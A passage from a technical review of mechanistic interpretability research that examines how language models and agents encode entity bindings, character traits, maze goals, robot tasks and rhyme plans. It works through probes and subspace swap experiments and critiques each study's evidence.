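2. Swap the whole vector at the same place, using pairs that differ only in the variable. If the whole vector has no effect and the subspace does, suspect a dormant direction. This takes one run per pair.
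3. In an MLP's hidden vector, remove the part of the subspace that the output matrix ignores, rescale what remains to unit length, and swap again.
4. Compare the altered activations with those from real prompts that have the same combination of values. For a joint swap, compare all the positions together.
5. Score parts of the output that should stay the same, and try to produce the same change by rewording the prompt.
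6. Test the chosen subspace on fresh pairs with new names and phrasings. The main cost is writing them.
7. Fit the controls: a new probe after any removal, and subspaces of equal rank taken from the directions of greatest variance as well as random ones.
8. Swap between all pairs in a sample to find where the alignment holds. For 200 prompts, this takes 39,800 runs.
9. Repeat the whole search with shuffled answers, and again on a model with random weights. Each repetition costs as much as the original search.

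## Results on entities and characters

Most subspace results about characters concern binding, such as how a model keeps track of who has what in "Ann has the key, Bob has the map."

### Labels that connect names with attributes

Feng and Steinhardt treat the matching labels that they found on names and countries in LLaMA-30B as vectors added to the content of each word:

h(Alice) = f(Alice) + b₁, h(France) = g(France) + c₁

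h(Bob) = f(Bob) + b₂, h(Thailand) = g(Thailand) + c₂

Here f and g give the word's content, and b and c are the labels for names and countries. We can't read the labels directly from the activations, but if we average over 500 samples and subtract the first name's activation from the second's, the content of the names cancels and b₂ − b₁ remains.

The model could instead store Alice's name at "France" and read the answer from there. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the entire vector at "France", in every layer, with the vector for another country from a text about different people. The model then answered that Alice lives in the new country. So even if the vector contains a resident's name, the model doesn't use that name to answer this question.

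The model might also match names and countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA models apply token positions within the attention computation, so the researchers could make the two names appear to swap positions without changing their vectors. Doing so barely changed the answers.

The labels also seem to work across different kinds of text. Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels in texts about three people, which lowered accuracy to chance (about a third). Adding labels measured on the same kind of text then gave 88 per cent accuracy, while labels from texts about favourite foods gave 80 per cent and labels from texts about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent. Random vectors gave 31 per cent.

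This is the relation pattern, except that each label can be present at more than one token. The name's label was present at both the name and the token after it, so Feng and Steinhardt always swapped the two together. Swapping at the name alone might have missed part of the effect.

Longer attributes are harder to test. When the attribute was a one-sentence biography, replacing the activation at its first token did not transfer it. Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that many tokens represent the biography. But the first token could not have held the whole biography anyway, because it can't attend to the tokens after it. Replacing the activations at the last token, or at all of them, would be a better test of how the biography is spread across tokens.

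They also found a task in which the model doesn't use matching labels. The prompt lists two options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", before showing a film review to classify. In Tulu-13B, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, they copied activations from a prompt with the two letters exchanged. Copying only the activations at the end of each option word and the space after it switched the answers almost completely. Those tokens are the same in both prompts, so attention must have carried the letter there. In this task, the end of the option holds the whole pairing, which is close to the one-position pattern.

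### A subspace for the labels

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, looked for the subspace that contains the labels. They used Tulu-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 numbers. First they moved the labels of two people to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a vector x to one name and y to its country, subtracted both from the other pair, and measured the probability F(x, y) of the right answer. The key quantity is

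H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y,

which shows how much x and y raise the probability when added together, beyond what each does alone. The leading singular vectors of H are the directions in which names and countries have to agree for the model to treat them as a pair.

The interchange intervention used texts with three people. Swapping the top 50 dimensions between any two names, in every layer, exchanged their countries, even though H came from texts about only two people. DAS, trained on two people, found subspaces that worked for the first and second person but not for the second and third. Random subspaces of every size failed.

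Feng and colleagues then used the subspace to read facts from a text. Linear probes at individual tokens picked out names, countries, foods and occupations. A similarity score matched each attribute with a name:

d(s, t) = h_s^T U S² U^T h_t,

where U holds the 50 directions and S their singular values. This combines activations from two positions, as a pooled probe does, but the model's own behaviour determines how the positions are compared. Each text contained six facts about two people.

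| Text | All six facts right, per cent | Overlap with the true list |
|---|---|---|
| Simple English sentences | 97 | 0.99 |
| English stories | 55 | 0.90 |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26 | 0.78 |

Overlap is the number of facts that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either. A random subspace in place of U scored 0.33 on the simple sentences, as expected from a method that finds every attribute but guesses the person. Such a method gets three of its six facts right, for an overlap of 3 / (6 + 6 − 3) = 0.33. A 50-dimensional DAS subspace scored only 0.35, although DAS could exchange the labels of two names. A subspace can pass this swap test and still be useless for reading the relation, because swapping requires only the code used at names, while matching names to attributes requires the codes at both to agree.

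When texts later used "the former" and "the latter", those phrases also had the same labels as the people they referred to. So a relation between a name and a country can coexist with copies of the label at several mentions of one person. However, the score was noisy and did not clearly separate the second person from the third, even though swaps between them worked.

When Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the simple sentences, they could recover all six facts from the model's answers in only 7 per cent of texts. The probes still recovered all six in 98 per cent, so the instruction apparently changed the model's answers without changing the pairs it had stored.

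### The order of mention

According to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, labels differ largely by the order in which the entities appear. Their texts place seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M") and end with "Box Z contains the". They took activations at the box's letter in that final phrase and computed the principal components over 1,000 texts. At layer 8 of Llama2-7B, the activations lined up along one component in order from the first box to the last.

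They then moved the activation for the first box along that direction:

x* = x + α B^T (B x + β v),

where B projects onto the subspace, v is one step, β is the number of steps and α is a scaling factor. One step tended to produce the second object, two steps the third, and so on. In the three examples they print in full, 15 of 18 answers are exactly right and the other three are off by one place. As written, the formula also multiplies the existing content of the subspace by 1 + α, and α was 3, so it may push activations well outside their normal range.

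The direction does not simply record token position. Filler phrases of different lengths at the start of the text shifted every later token, but the value along the direction had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. The subspace grew when one box held several objects, and predicting the order of all the objects in the box took more than 20 dimensions.

This intervention changes which entry the model looks up but does not change the earlier list. The box letter in the question holds a pointer to one entry, and the object is stored elsewhere. A swap at one position works only because the other positions still hold the list. The 2024 version of *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* notes that the work covers only questions that go from box to object and does not explain which components create or use the subspace.

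In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger found that retrieval by order becomes unreliable for the middle entries as the number of entities grows, and that models supplement it with other mechanisms. This fits the result for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, where swapping the list position worked poorly in the middle of the list. Binding subspaces may be more robust. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a binding subspace kept its structure when the researchers shuffled or removed parts of the text, and that steering within it still changed the output.

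*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested whether a model keeps a running summary of every box as the contents change. It used 100 yes-or-no probes, one for each object, on texts with seven boxes and up to three objects in each. In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes did not find the contents of all the boxes at the final token. The accuracy measure inflates the scores of probes that always answer "not present", so low scores are fairly convincing evidence that no linear summary is there. The contents may instead be spread over the tokens that mention the boxes, but the probes' failure at the final token can't establish that.

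### Two characters in one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether the vector at one token can describe two people at once. They wrote 10,000 prompts for Qwen3-32B, each with eight characters. Four sentences about each character hint at one of 15 traits, such as patience or courage. They recorded the activation in layer 45 of 64 at every full stop, which gives 32 vectors per prompt.

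At each full stop, their probe predicts the traits of all the characters introduced so far. It has four linear classifiers, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much weight each slot gets:

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_ek W_k h), with α_e = softmax(R_e h).

W_k is the classifier for slot k, and R_e is the router for character e. All characters share the same slots, so a slot is useful only if several characters' traits appear in the same form.

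The probe identified the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. Accuracy fell for earlier characters, except the first in the list, whose trait remained readable long afterwards. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one.

| Number of slots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, per cent | 29.7 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 56.3 |

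These averages look low because they include characters mentioned long before. Each prompt has 144 pairs of a full stop and a character introduced by that point. The character is the current one in 32 pairs and the previous one in 28. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed among the 15 traits for the rest would score about 27 per cent. If it also got the previous character right, it would score about 46 per cent. The first two slots score slightly higher than that.

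The current and previous slots read nearly unrelated directions (their weights have a correlation of 0.11). The similarities between traits also differed between slots, with a correlation of only 0.34. On the filler-role account, we would expect a closer match because both roles would use the same trait vectors. But probe weights depend on noise as well as on the trait, so they may differ more than the underlying representations.

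The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Neither speaker had a slot of their own. Traits that the user or the assistant claimed for themselves looked the same as those of invented characters.

To find out which information the model uses, Bogdan and Lindsey used short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny," followed by sentences about David and Elaine. In one test, they asked who came after Alice. The source prompt swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. They replaced the activations for the sentences about Bob and David, in all layers, with those from the source prompt. These sentences were worded the same in both prompts, but the output shifted from Bob towards David. The model therefore uses the record of Alice at the next character's tokens to work out who came next.

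The result was different when the question was whether anyone on the list was tall. Nobody was tall in the base prompt, but Alice was in the source prompt. Replacing the activations at Alice's sentence made the model more likely to answer yes, while replacing those at Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The same happened when the model had to name the tall character.

A further test changed only a direction instead of whole vectors. For each trait, Bogdan and Lindsey averaged the activations at the trait words that followed a character with that trait. At the word "cool", they used these averages to change the represented trait of the previous character from "tall" to "uncool", then asked the model whether any neighbouring characters conflicted. The model became more likely to report a conflict only when they changed the inputs to the MLPs, not when they changed what attention reads from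 that token. The MLPs at Bob's tokens seem to compare the two characters, producing a result that later tokens can use.

So Alice's trait has copies at two characters' tokens, but the model does not use them interchangeably. The four patterns describe where a variable is available, but the model may use different positions to answer different questions. The probes were trained on four-sentence descriptions, while the swaps used single short sentences, so the probe scores may not apply exactly to the swaps.

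Models may also struggle to store two pairings on one token. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", the word "food" is the object of both Alice's and Bob's actions. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance at completing sentences about who prepared what, while most models were nearly perfect when each action had its own sentence. Claude Opus-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro mostly succeeded even with the shared word. Without tests of their activations, we can't say whether they store both pairings on that word or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

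### Pointers to what a character believes

Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct belief stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. At the last token of the prompt, a colon, they replaced the residual stream with one from a source story that had the characters in reverse order and different drinks.

In one range of layers, the model then named the other character's drink from the base story. The colon therefore held a pointer to the first or second character, not yet the answer. The drink token carries the same order information, so a later attention head can find the match and copy the drink to the colon. Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback.

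The pattern therefore changes with depth. Before the lookback, the answer depends on a match between the pointer at the colon and the order information at the drink, while after it the colon holds the drink. This experiment provides little evidence about beliefs as distinct from facts, because each question is about a character and a container that character filled.

*Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, a follow-up blog post by jackransome still marked as work in progress, examined the pointers in Qwen3-14B. The stories had two to six characters, with random padding to separate a character's order from the token's position. Linear probes at the names identified each character's order with 98 per cent accuracy. Projected onto the three leading directions of the probes' weights, the activations formed a neat curve from the first character to the last.

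To test whether the model used this curve, jackransome waited until the colon had received its pointer, then swapped the three-dimensional projections at two characters' names. If the drink tokens later copied their order information from the names, the pointer should now lead to the wrong drink. The swap did not change the answer at any layer tested. Swapping a subspace of the same size learned by gradient descent, as in DAS, changed the answer as predicted in 86 per cent of 64 new prompts.

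| Position | Probe accuracy, per cent | Swap of probe subspace succeeds, per cent | Swap of learned subspace succeeds, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names before the question | 98 | 0 | 86 |
| Final colon | 98 | 60 | 88 |

The contrast at the names is striking but has two weaknesses. First, probes for six characters can use up to five dimensions, and the swap included only three, so it may have missed dimensions that matter. Second, training selected the learned subspace for its effect on the output, so the subspace may include a dormant direction. Its clusters for each character don't rule this out, because a mixture that includes a dormant direction can also show clusters.

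Within the learned subspace, names in the opening sentence clustered separately from the same names in later sentences, so the model seems to encode the order differently at different mentions. At the colon, the shape of the curve changed with the number of characters in the story. A single linear probe for all the stories would tend to miss such a code, though jackransome cautions that another variable mixed into the subspace could produce the same results.

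### Choosing a pronoun

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that refer to a technician as "they", then to a customer as "she", and then leave a blank for the technician's pronoun. A model might retrieve the pronoun paired with the technician (group binding), repeat the latest pronoun (recency), or follow a stereotype and choose "he".

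The researchers used Boundless DAS to look for a subspace for each mechanism (recency, group binding and stereotypes) in six models. Accuracy at the best layers ranged from 60 to 100 per cent, depending on the model and the mechanism. When the researchers tested each subspace on the prompts designed for the others, recency was the most distinct. In Gemma-2-9B, its subspace scored 99 per cent on the prompts designed to isolate recency, and 12 and 0 per cent on the other two sets. The subspaces for group binding and stereotypes tended to succeed and fail together.

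But some prompt pairs make it hard to tell the mechanisms apart. In one example, the source text calls the technician "she" and the base text calls the customer "she". Transferring either the technician's pronoun or the finished answer should produce "she". A model that repeats the most recent pronoun would also answer "she", even if the swap did nothing.

Trinley and colleagues also combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Across ten models, its predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the real probabilities. They describe this as explaining 91 to 99.5 per cent of behaviour, which is an overstatement because a prediction of equal odds scores 0.89 when the real probabilities are 70, 20 and 10 per cent. The stereotype term alone scored between 0.87 and 0.99. The formula uses swaps of whole vectors, so its fit does not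 test the learned subspaces.

Trinley and colleagues call the mechanisms "distributed", meaning across layers, but the evidence for this is unsettled. For OLMo-2-7B, the paper's text places group binding, recency and stereotype at layers 8, 6 and 0, while a table gives 14, 16 and 14. The paper does not compare token positions, so its subspace results don't support any of the four patterns. Its experiment on attention heads is more relevant. Switching off 11 heads at the last token of OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy from 94 to 16 per cent, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. The last token evidently depends on a few heads to bring in the right pronoun from earlier in the text.

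### What a probe at one position would have suggested

| Variable | Likely conclusion from a probe at one position | Result of interventions | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives in which country (Feng and Steinhardt) | "France" holds the country, and perhaps the resident's name | Answers depend on matching labels | Relation |
| Letter of an answer option (Feng and Steinhardt) | The end of the option holds the letter | Copying activations there switches the answers | Close to one position |
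| Which box to look up (Dai and colleagues) | The box letter in the question holds its order | Shifting the order changes the object | Pointer at one position, object elsewhere |
| Trait of the previous character (Bogdan and Lindsey) | The next character's tokens hold it | The model uses it to compare neighbours, but not to find a tall character | Copies with different uses |
| Order of a character (jackransome) | The name holds it along a neat curve | Swapping the curve does nothing, but a learned subspace works | Copies in different codes, perhaps |
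| Pronoun of a character (Trinley and colleagues) | Unknown, as the study compares no positions | Swaps change the pronoun | Undetermined |

In most of these cases, the probe would have correctly identified what the vector contains. For the option letter and the box order, it would also have located a place where an intervention works. With Bob's tokens, the mistake would have been to assume that the model uses Alice's trait for every question about her. With jackransome's curve, the probe would have found the right tokens but probably the wrong directions, and probing more positions would not have corrected the directions.

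## Results on goals and plans

There is less evidence about goals than about entities. Researchers have probed agents for their goals, swapped whole activations between tasks, and steered robots along directions computed from their instructions. But no published study seems to have found a small goal subspace in a language-model agent and swapped it at several token positions. The grid-maze study by Arghal and colleagues comes closest.

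An earlier test of this kind studied an agent that was not a language model. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined an image-processing network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned by trial and error to reach a piece of cheese. Halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and high values in 11 of them marked the cheese's position. The researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same position. Raising a single number often drew the agent towards the matching part of the maze. But moving the cheese itself steered the agent more effectively than editing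 all 11 channels, so the network must also represent the cheese's position in other ways.

### An agent in a grid of tokens

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, text mazes of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. Each cell is one token, either a letter for the agent or the goal, or a symbol for a wall or an open square. The model sees the whole grid, reasons briefly and chooses one of four moves. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, but the agent picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs.

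The researchers recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, on three tokens that are the same after every prompt: the marker that closes the user's message, the marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". They recorded it before the model reasons and again at the matching tokens afterwards.

Arghal and colleagues' probe takes an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and classifies the cell as agent, goal, wall, open or padding (for positions outside a small grid). Repeating this for every cell produces a map. The table gives results in per cent from their conference presentation, for a nonlinear probe with 1,024 hidden units at layer 15, before reasoning. Recall is the share of true goal cells that the probe labels as goals, and precision is the share of cells labelled as goals that are goals.

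| Grid | Agent: recall | Agent: precision | Goal: recall | Goal: precision | Highest-ranked goal cell is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 100 | 20 | 99 | 30 | 80 |
| 9 × 9 | 99 | 13 | 93 | 18 | 52 |
| 11 × 11 | 85 | 21 | 83 | 15 | 37 |
| 13 × 13 | 71 | 18 | 94 | 9 | 40 |
| 15 × 15 | 72 | 12 | 87 | 7 | 20 |

Each grid has one goal, so dividing recall by precision gives the average number of cells per grid that the probe labels as the goal. This is about 3 on the smallest grids and 12 on the largest. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map. However, when training the probe, they repeated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common, which encourages a probe to label too many cells as agent or goal. Some of this coarseness may therefore come from the probe.

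The last column avoids this problem because it uses only the cell with the highest goal probability. On 15 × 15 grids, that cell was the goal 20 per cent of the time and was on average less than two steps from it. Random guessing among 225 cells would do far worse, so the three tokens carry information about where the goal is.

The probe's overall accuracy of about 75 per cent on 11 × 11 grids is much weaker evidence, because marking the 40 outer cells as walls and the other 81 as open would average around 85 per cent over the study's range of densities, without any access to the model. This method would get 98 per cent of cells right on an empty grid and about 72 per cent on a maze with one-cell corridors and no loops, which is roughly what the densest grids look like.

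### Why the linear probe had to do badly

A linear probe on the same inputs did much worse, and Arghal and colleagues infer that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But this probe would have failed even if the encoding were perfectly linear. For an activation h and a cell (x, y), its score for class c is

s_c = w_c · h + u_c x + v_c y + b_c.

The term w_c · h is the same for every cell of a grid, so changing the activation shifts every cell's goal score by the same amount and can't affect which cell scores highest. The highest-scoring cell depends only on u_c x + v_c y, which is greatest at the same corner of every grid of a given size.

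The activation can still shift the map a little, because each cell gets the label of whichever class scores highest there. The border between classes c and d is the line

(u_c − u_d) x + (v_c − v_d) y = (w_d − w_c) · h + b_d − b_c.

Changing the activation shifts this line but doesn't change its angle. In a single row, for example, the probe could single out the correct goal cell only by giving every cell to its left one label and every cell to its right another. It also can't label the outer walls correctly, because lines of this kind divide the grid into one convex region per class, and a ring around the edge is not convex.

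Now suppose that two directions in the activation give the goal's column g_x and row g_y exactly. A cell is the goal if its squared distance from (g_x, g_y) is zero, and that distance is

(x − g_x)² + (y − g_y)² = x² − 2x g_x + g_x² + y² − 2y g_y + g_y².

The terms x g_x and y g_y each multiply a cell coordinate by a number read from the activation. The linear probe can only add the coordinate and the number, but a hidden layer can approximate their product, so the nonlinear probe would do better regardless of how the model stored the goal.

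The size of the gap is also uncertain. For 11 × 11 grids, the paper's text gives 75.7 per cent for the nonlinear probe and 39.1 for the linear one. The conference presentation gives 74.7 and 31.6 for that size, and 39.1 is the linear probe's score on 15 × 15 grids. Both gaps are wide, but neither is good evidence of nonlinear encoding.

Arghal and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by training linear and nonlinear probes to predict the number of steps to the goal, a property of the whole grid that doesn't require comparing the activation with a cell's coordinates. The linear probe had an R² of 0.42 before reasoning and 0.47 after, while the nonlinear probe had 0.40 and 0.36. Before reasoning, the nonlinear probe had a slightly smaller average error, at 3.16 steps against the linear probe's 3.40, but the large gap from the earlier comparison was gone. One could test whether the goal's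 location has a linear code by predicting its row and column directly from the activation, or by training a separate direction for each cell, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did with small maze transformers.

### Moves, plans and the effect of reasoning

Arghal and colleagues found that the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map 82.5 per cent of the time. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They take this as a sign that many of the agent's errors come from an inaccurate internal map.

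That may be true, but the comparison needs a baseline. Often two of the four moves bring the agent closer to the goal, so some moves that are wrong on the real grid will be optimal by chance on a map with the goal slightly misplaced. For every grid size, the real grid also predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on grid size. Allowing up to ten candidate cells for the agent and the goal made the decoded maps fit the moves better than the real grid did, but it also gave each move many more chances to count as optimal.

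The probe's overall accuracy on 11 × 11 grids fell from 75 per cent before the model reasoned to 60 per cent afterwards. For the goal, recall fell from 83 to 56 per cent and precision from 15 to 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing the grid to choosing the next move.

The vectors at the grid tokens can't have changed during reasoning, though, because later tokens do not affect earlier ones, so anything the model had recorded there was still available afterwards. The fall in probe accuracy concerns only the last three tokens. By then the model has usually written out its reasoning and can retrieve its chosen move from that text. A probe fitted before reasoning would also lose accuracy if the same information moved to other directions, so the comparison requires a new probe fitted to the later activations.

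To look for plans, they trained a small transformer to predict the next ten moves at once from all three tokens together. Their best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3 per cent of the time before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent for uniform guessing.

Uniform guessing is a weak baseline because moves in a corridor tend to repeat. A decoder that used only the most common routes in the training data would be a better one. Arghal and colleagues argue that their decoder wasn't solving the maze, since a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one. But with only 3,000 training runs, the larger decoder may have overfitted.

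### What the swaps in the maze show

The researchers also swapped activations between pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of either the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both grids. They replaced whole vectors at all the grid tokens, at only the changed cells, or at the tokens just before or after the reasoning. None of the 456 swaps at a single layer (7, 15 or 23) changed the model's move, but swapping all layers together always did.

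The all-layer swaps were guaranteed to succeed, like any complete swap. The two prompts are identical outside the changed cells, so replacing the vectors at those cells in every layer has the same effect as editing the prompt.

Arghal and colleagues write in the main text that all-layer swaps worked only at the grid tokens and at the token just before the move. Success at that last token was guaranteed, because its final vector determines what the model writes next.

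If all-layer swaps worked only at those two places, they must have failed at the three tokens before the reasoning, where the probes recovered the map. That would be the experiment's most informative result. It would suggest that the model doesn't need the map at those tokens, perhaps because it can read the grid directly at later tokens. But an appendix describes all-layer swaps as always effective without mentioning this limit, so whether they failed there needs checking.

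The 456 failures are harder to interpret. There were 24 combinations of site, layer and direction (four sites, three layers and two directions), which gives 19 swaps per combination if they were evenly divided. Even if all 19 fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 15 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so a swap at the grid tokens in layer 23 leaves little or no opportunity for later tokens to attend to the new vectors. If the original reasoning stayed in the context after a swap, it would also have indicated which move to make.

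Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across layers, but it could equally be spread across positions. By layer 7, later tokens may already hold information copied from the original grid, and a swap at the grid tokens doesn't change those copies. Replacing the activations of every token from the grid onwards in one layer would have to succeed, so some set of positions that includes the grid and some or all of the later tokens must be enough. A test across positions should look for the smallest such set, and for a small subspace of the activations there.

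### How to run the subspace test on this agent

Such a test needs pairs of grids in which copying the goal, the agent's location or the finished answer from the source grid to the base grid would each lead to a different move. Open 7 × 7 grids allow this. In the following example, coordinates are (row, column), counted from 0 at the top left. The base grid has the agent at (3, 3) and the goal at (3, 5), and the source grid has the agent at (5, 5) and the goal at (5, 3).

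| What the swap moves into the base run | Agent | Goal | Predicted move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 3) | (3, 5) | Right |
| The goal | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | Down |
| The agent's location | (5, 5) | (3, 5) | Up |
| Both locations, or the finished answer | (5, 5) | (5, 3) | Left |

Adding a wall at (5, 4) in the base grid would distinguish between the two possibilities in the last row. With both locations moved, the agent would have to go up and around the wall, while the finished answer would still be "left".

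1. Build many such pairs, and keep those for which the model moves correctly on all four grids. Reserve some goal cells and wall layouts for the final test.
2. Prevent the model from copying the move from old reasoning. The simplest way is to supply an empty reasoning section and the beginning of the answer, so that the next token is the move. If the model then fails too often, let it reason afresh after each swap and sample several answers.
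3. Label positions by role: the goal's cell, the agent's cell, other cells, line breaks, the three tokens after the prompt, and the token before the move.
4. For each role and layer, train linear probes to predict the goal's row and column from the activation alone. Then test each probe at the other roles, to see whether they share a code.
5. Fit a subspace for the goal's location, using class means and DAS. The goal can be in any of 5 rows and 5 columns. Two dimensions are enough if rows and columns each lie along a line, 8 if every row and every column has its own direction, and 24 if every cell does.
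6. Fit another subspace for whether a cell contains the goal. The model may store the location simply as a mark on the goal's token, much as the maze network marked the cheese at one place in a channel. Moving the goal then means removing the mark from one token and adding it to another.
7. At one layer at a time, swap each subspace at single positions, then at growing sets, and record the share of each of the four moves. As a positive control, swap whole vectors at every position, which must produce "left".
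8. Remove the subspace instead of swapping it, and repeat the swaps with random subspaces and with the directions of greatest variance. Check that the agent still avoids walls.

If an 8-dimensional swap at the three tokens after the prompt makes the agent go down, those tokens hold a goal location that the model uses. If the swap works only when it includes many later tokens, the model probably keeps copies of the location. If moving the mark between two cells is enough to redirect the agent up to some middle layer, later tokens get the location from the grid up to that layer.

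This mostly extends the work of Arghal and colleagues, who list layer- and position-specific interventions as future work. Their study is part of a larger project, which Arghal, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Introducing Project Telos*. They announced a series of posts there and included interventions on goal-directed behaviour in the subtitle. As of early December 2026, the project does not seem to have published a follow-up on the maze agent.

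### Goals in robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five of these models in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. In one, π0.5, a language model processes the images and the instruction, and a second network called the action expert generates the movements. Linear discriminant analysis on the action expert's last layer identified which of four tasks the robot was doing; its accuracy was 71.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

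The researchers then picked the 20 numbers in the 1,024-number activation that mattered most for telling the tasks apart, and copied them from a run of one task into a run of another. The robot mostly carried on with its original task, succeeding every time for three of the five task pairs and 67 per cent of the time for a fourth. Copying all 1,024 numbers reduced success to zero for four of the pairs.

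They take this as evidence that the model keeps the identity of the goal separate from the control of movement, and acknowledge that it doesn't show control over the goal. Even the claim about separation seems too strong, because an unused subspace would give the same result, and 20 numbers chosen at random quite possibly would too. Copying 15 numbers that they had linked to movement didn't disturb the task either.

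In the study's main result, copying whole activations made π0.5 follow the other task's path in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 runs. On a real robot arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording, and the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the model ties its movements to fixed coordinates, because they had overwritten the expert's last two layers at every token that produces a movement. Any model would then replay something close to the recorded movements, wherever the object was.

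Their experiments on instructions reveal more about token positions. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then changed the activations at those tokens in one layer to see whether the robot would do the original task. One edit added a separate vector at each position, equal to the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and the filler. Another averaged these differences over positions and added the same direction everywhere. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the task.

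| Edit | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Real instruction | 93 | 92 | 96 | 91 |
| Separate vector at each position | not tested | 52 | 56 | 93 |
| Same direction at every position | 75 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Random direction | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

In π0.5, one direction shared across token positions restores most of the lost performance, but the other three models need an edit that varies by position. A researcher who searched SmolVLA for a shared goal direction would have found nothing, even though the instruction tokens carry the goal.

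The shared direction in π0.5 may represent the words in the instruction rather than an abstract goal. It worked in layers 2 and 5, while an earlier trial at layers 9 and 13 had failed. In such early layers, a token's vector still largely reflects its own word, so the average may just record which words the instruction contains. That would be enough to distinguish between only ten tasks. The edits also came from runs in the same scene and were tested without a competing instruction, so it is unclear whether they could replace one goal with another.

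### Directions in space

In the maze, a swap that produces "left" could also mean that the subspace holds the goal's direction from the agent. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) looked for representations of such spatial relations in a Llama-3.2 model, using sentences like "The cup is above the table". Linear probes at the last token before the full stop identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence names it.

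Principal component analysis of the probe directions gave a three-dimensional subspace. In this subspace, "left" and "right" point in almost opposite directions, as do "above" and "below" and "in front" and "behind". The sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" points in almost the same direction as the vector for "diagonally above and to the right".

The projection makes the relations look closer to exact opposites than they are in the full activation space. If two relations are exact opposites, the cosine between them is 1 after one is reversed. For "in front" and "behind" at layer 24, this cosine was 0.995 in the three-dimensional subspace but 0.11 in the full space, where the two directions are almost perpendicular. The projection discards most of what distinguishes them.

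To test whether the model uses the subspace, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the subspace's directions at the final token and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3 per cent of cases overall. It did so every time for "above", "below" and "left", but in 62 per cent of cases for "in front" and only 5 per cent for "behind".

Even where the scores were perfect, the edit may have only made the expected word more likely, without moving the object in an internal map. The edit came just before the answer, and success meant that the expected word appeared. A better test would ask a question whose answer doesn't contain that word, such as which of two objects would get wet first in the rain. All of these tests used the final token, so they also don't establish whether each object's own tokens hold its location.

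### Rhymes planned in advance

Rhyming couplets allow a cleaner comparison between reading a variable at a position and changing it there. To complete a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", a model has to end the second line with a word such as "night". It could choose that word at the line break or only when it reaches the end of the second line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

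One study trained linear probes to predict the second rhyme word from earlier activations. Probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did much better than probes at the tokens that followed. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the advantage of the line break over the next token became clear only in the largest models. In ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the signal seems specific to rhyme.

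Ma and Rui then replaced the vector at one of these two places with the vector from a prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the new word when they replaced the vectors at all layers at once.

| Model | Swap at the last word, per cent | Swap at the line break, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
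| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
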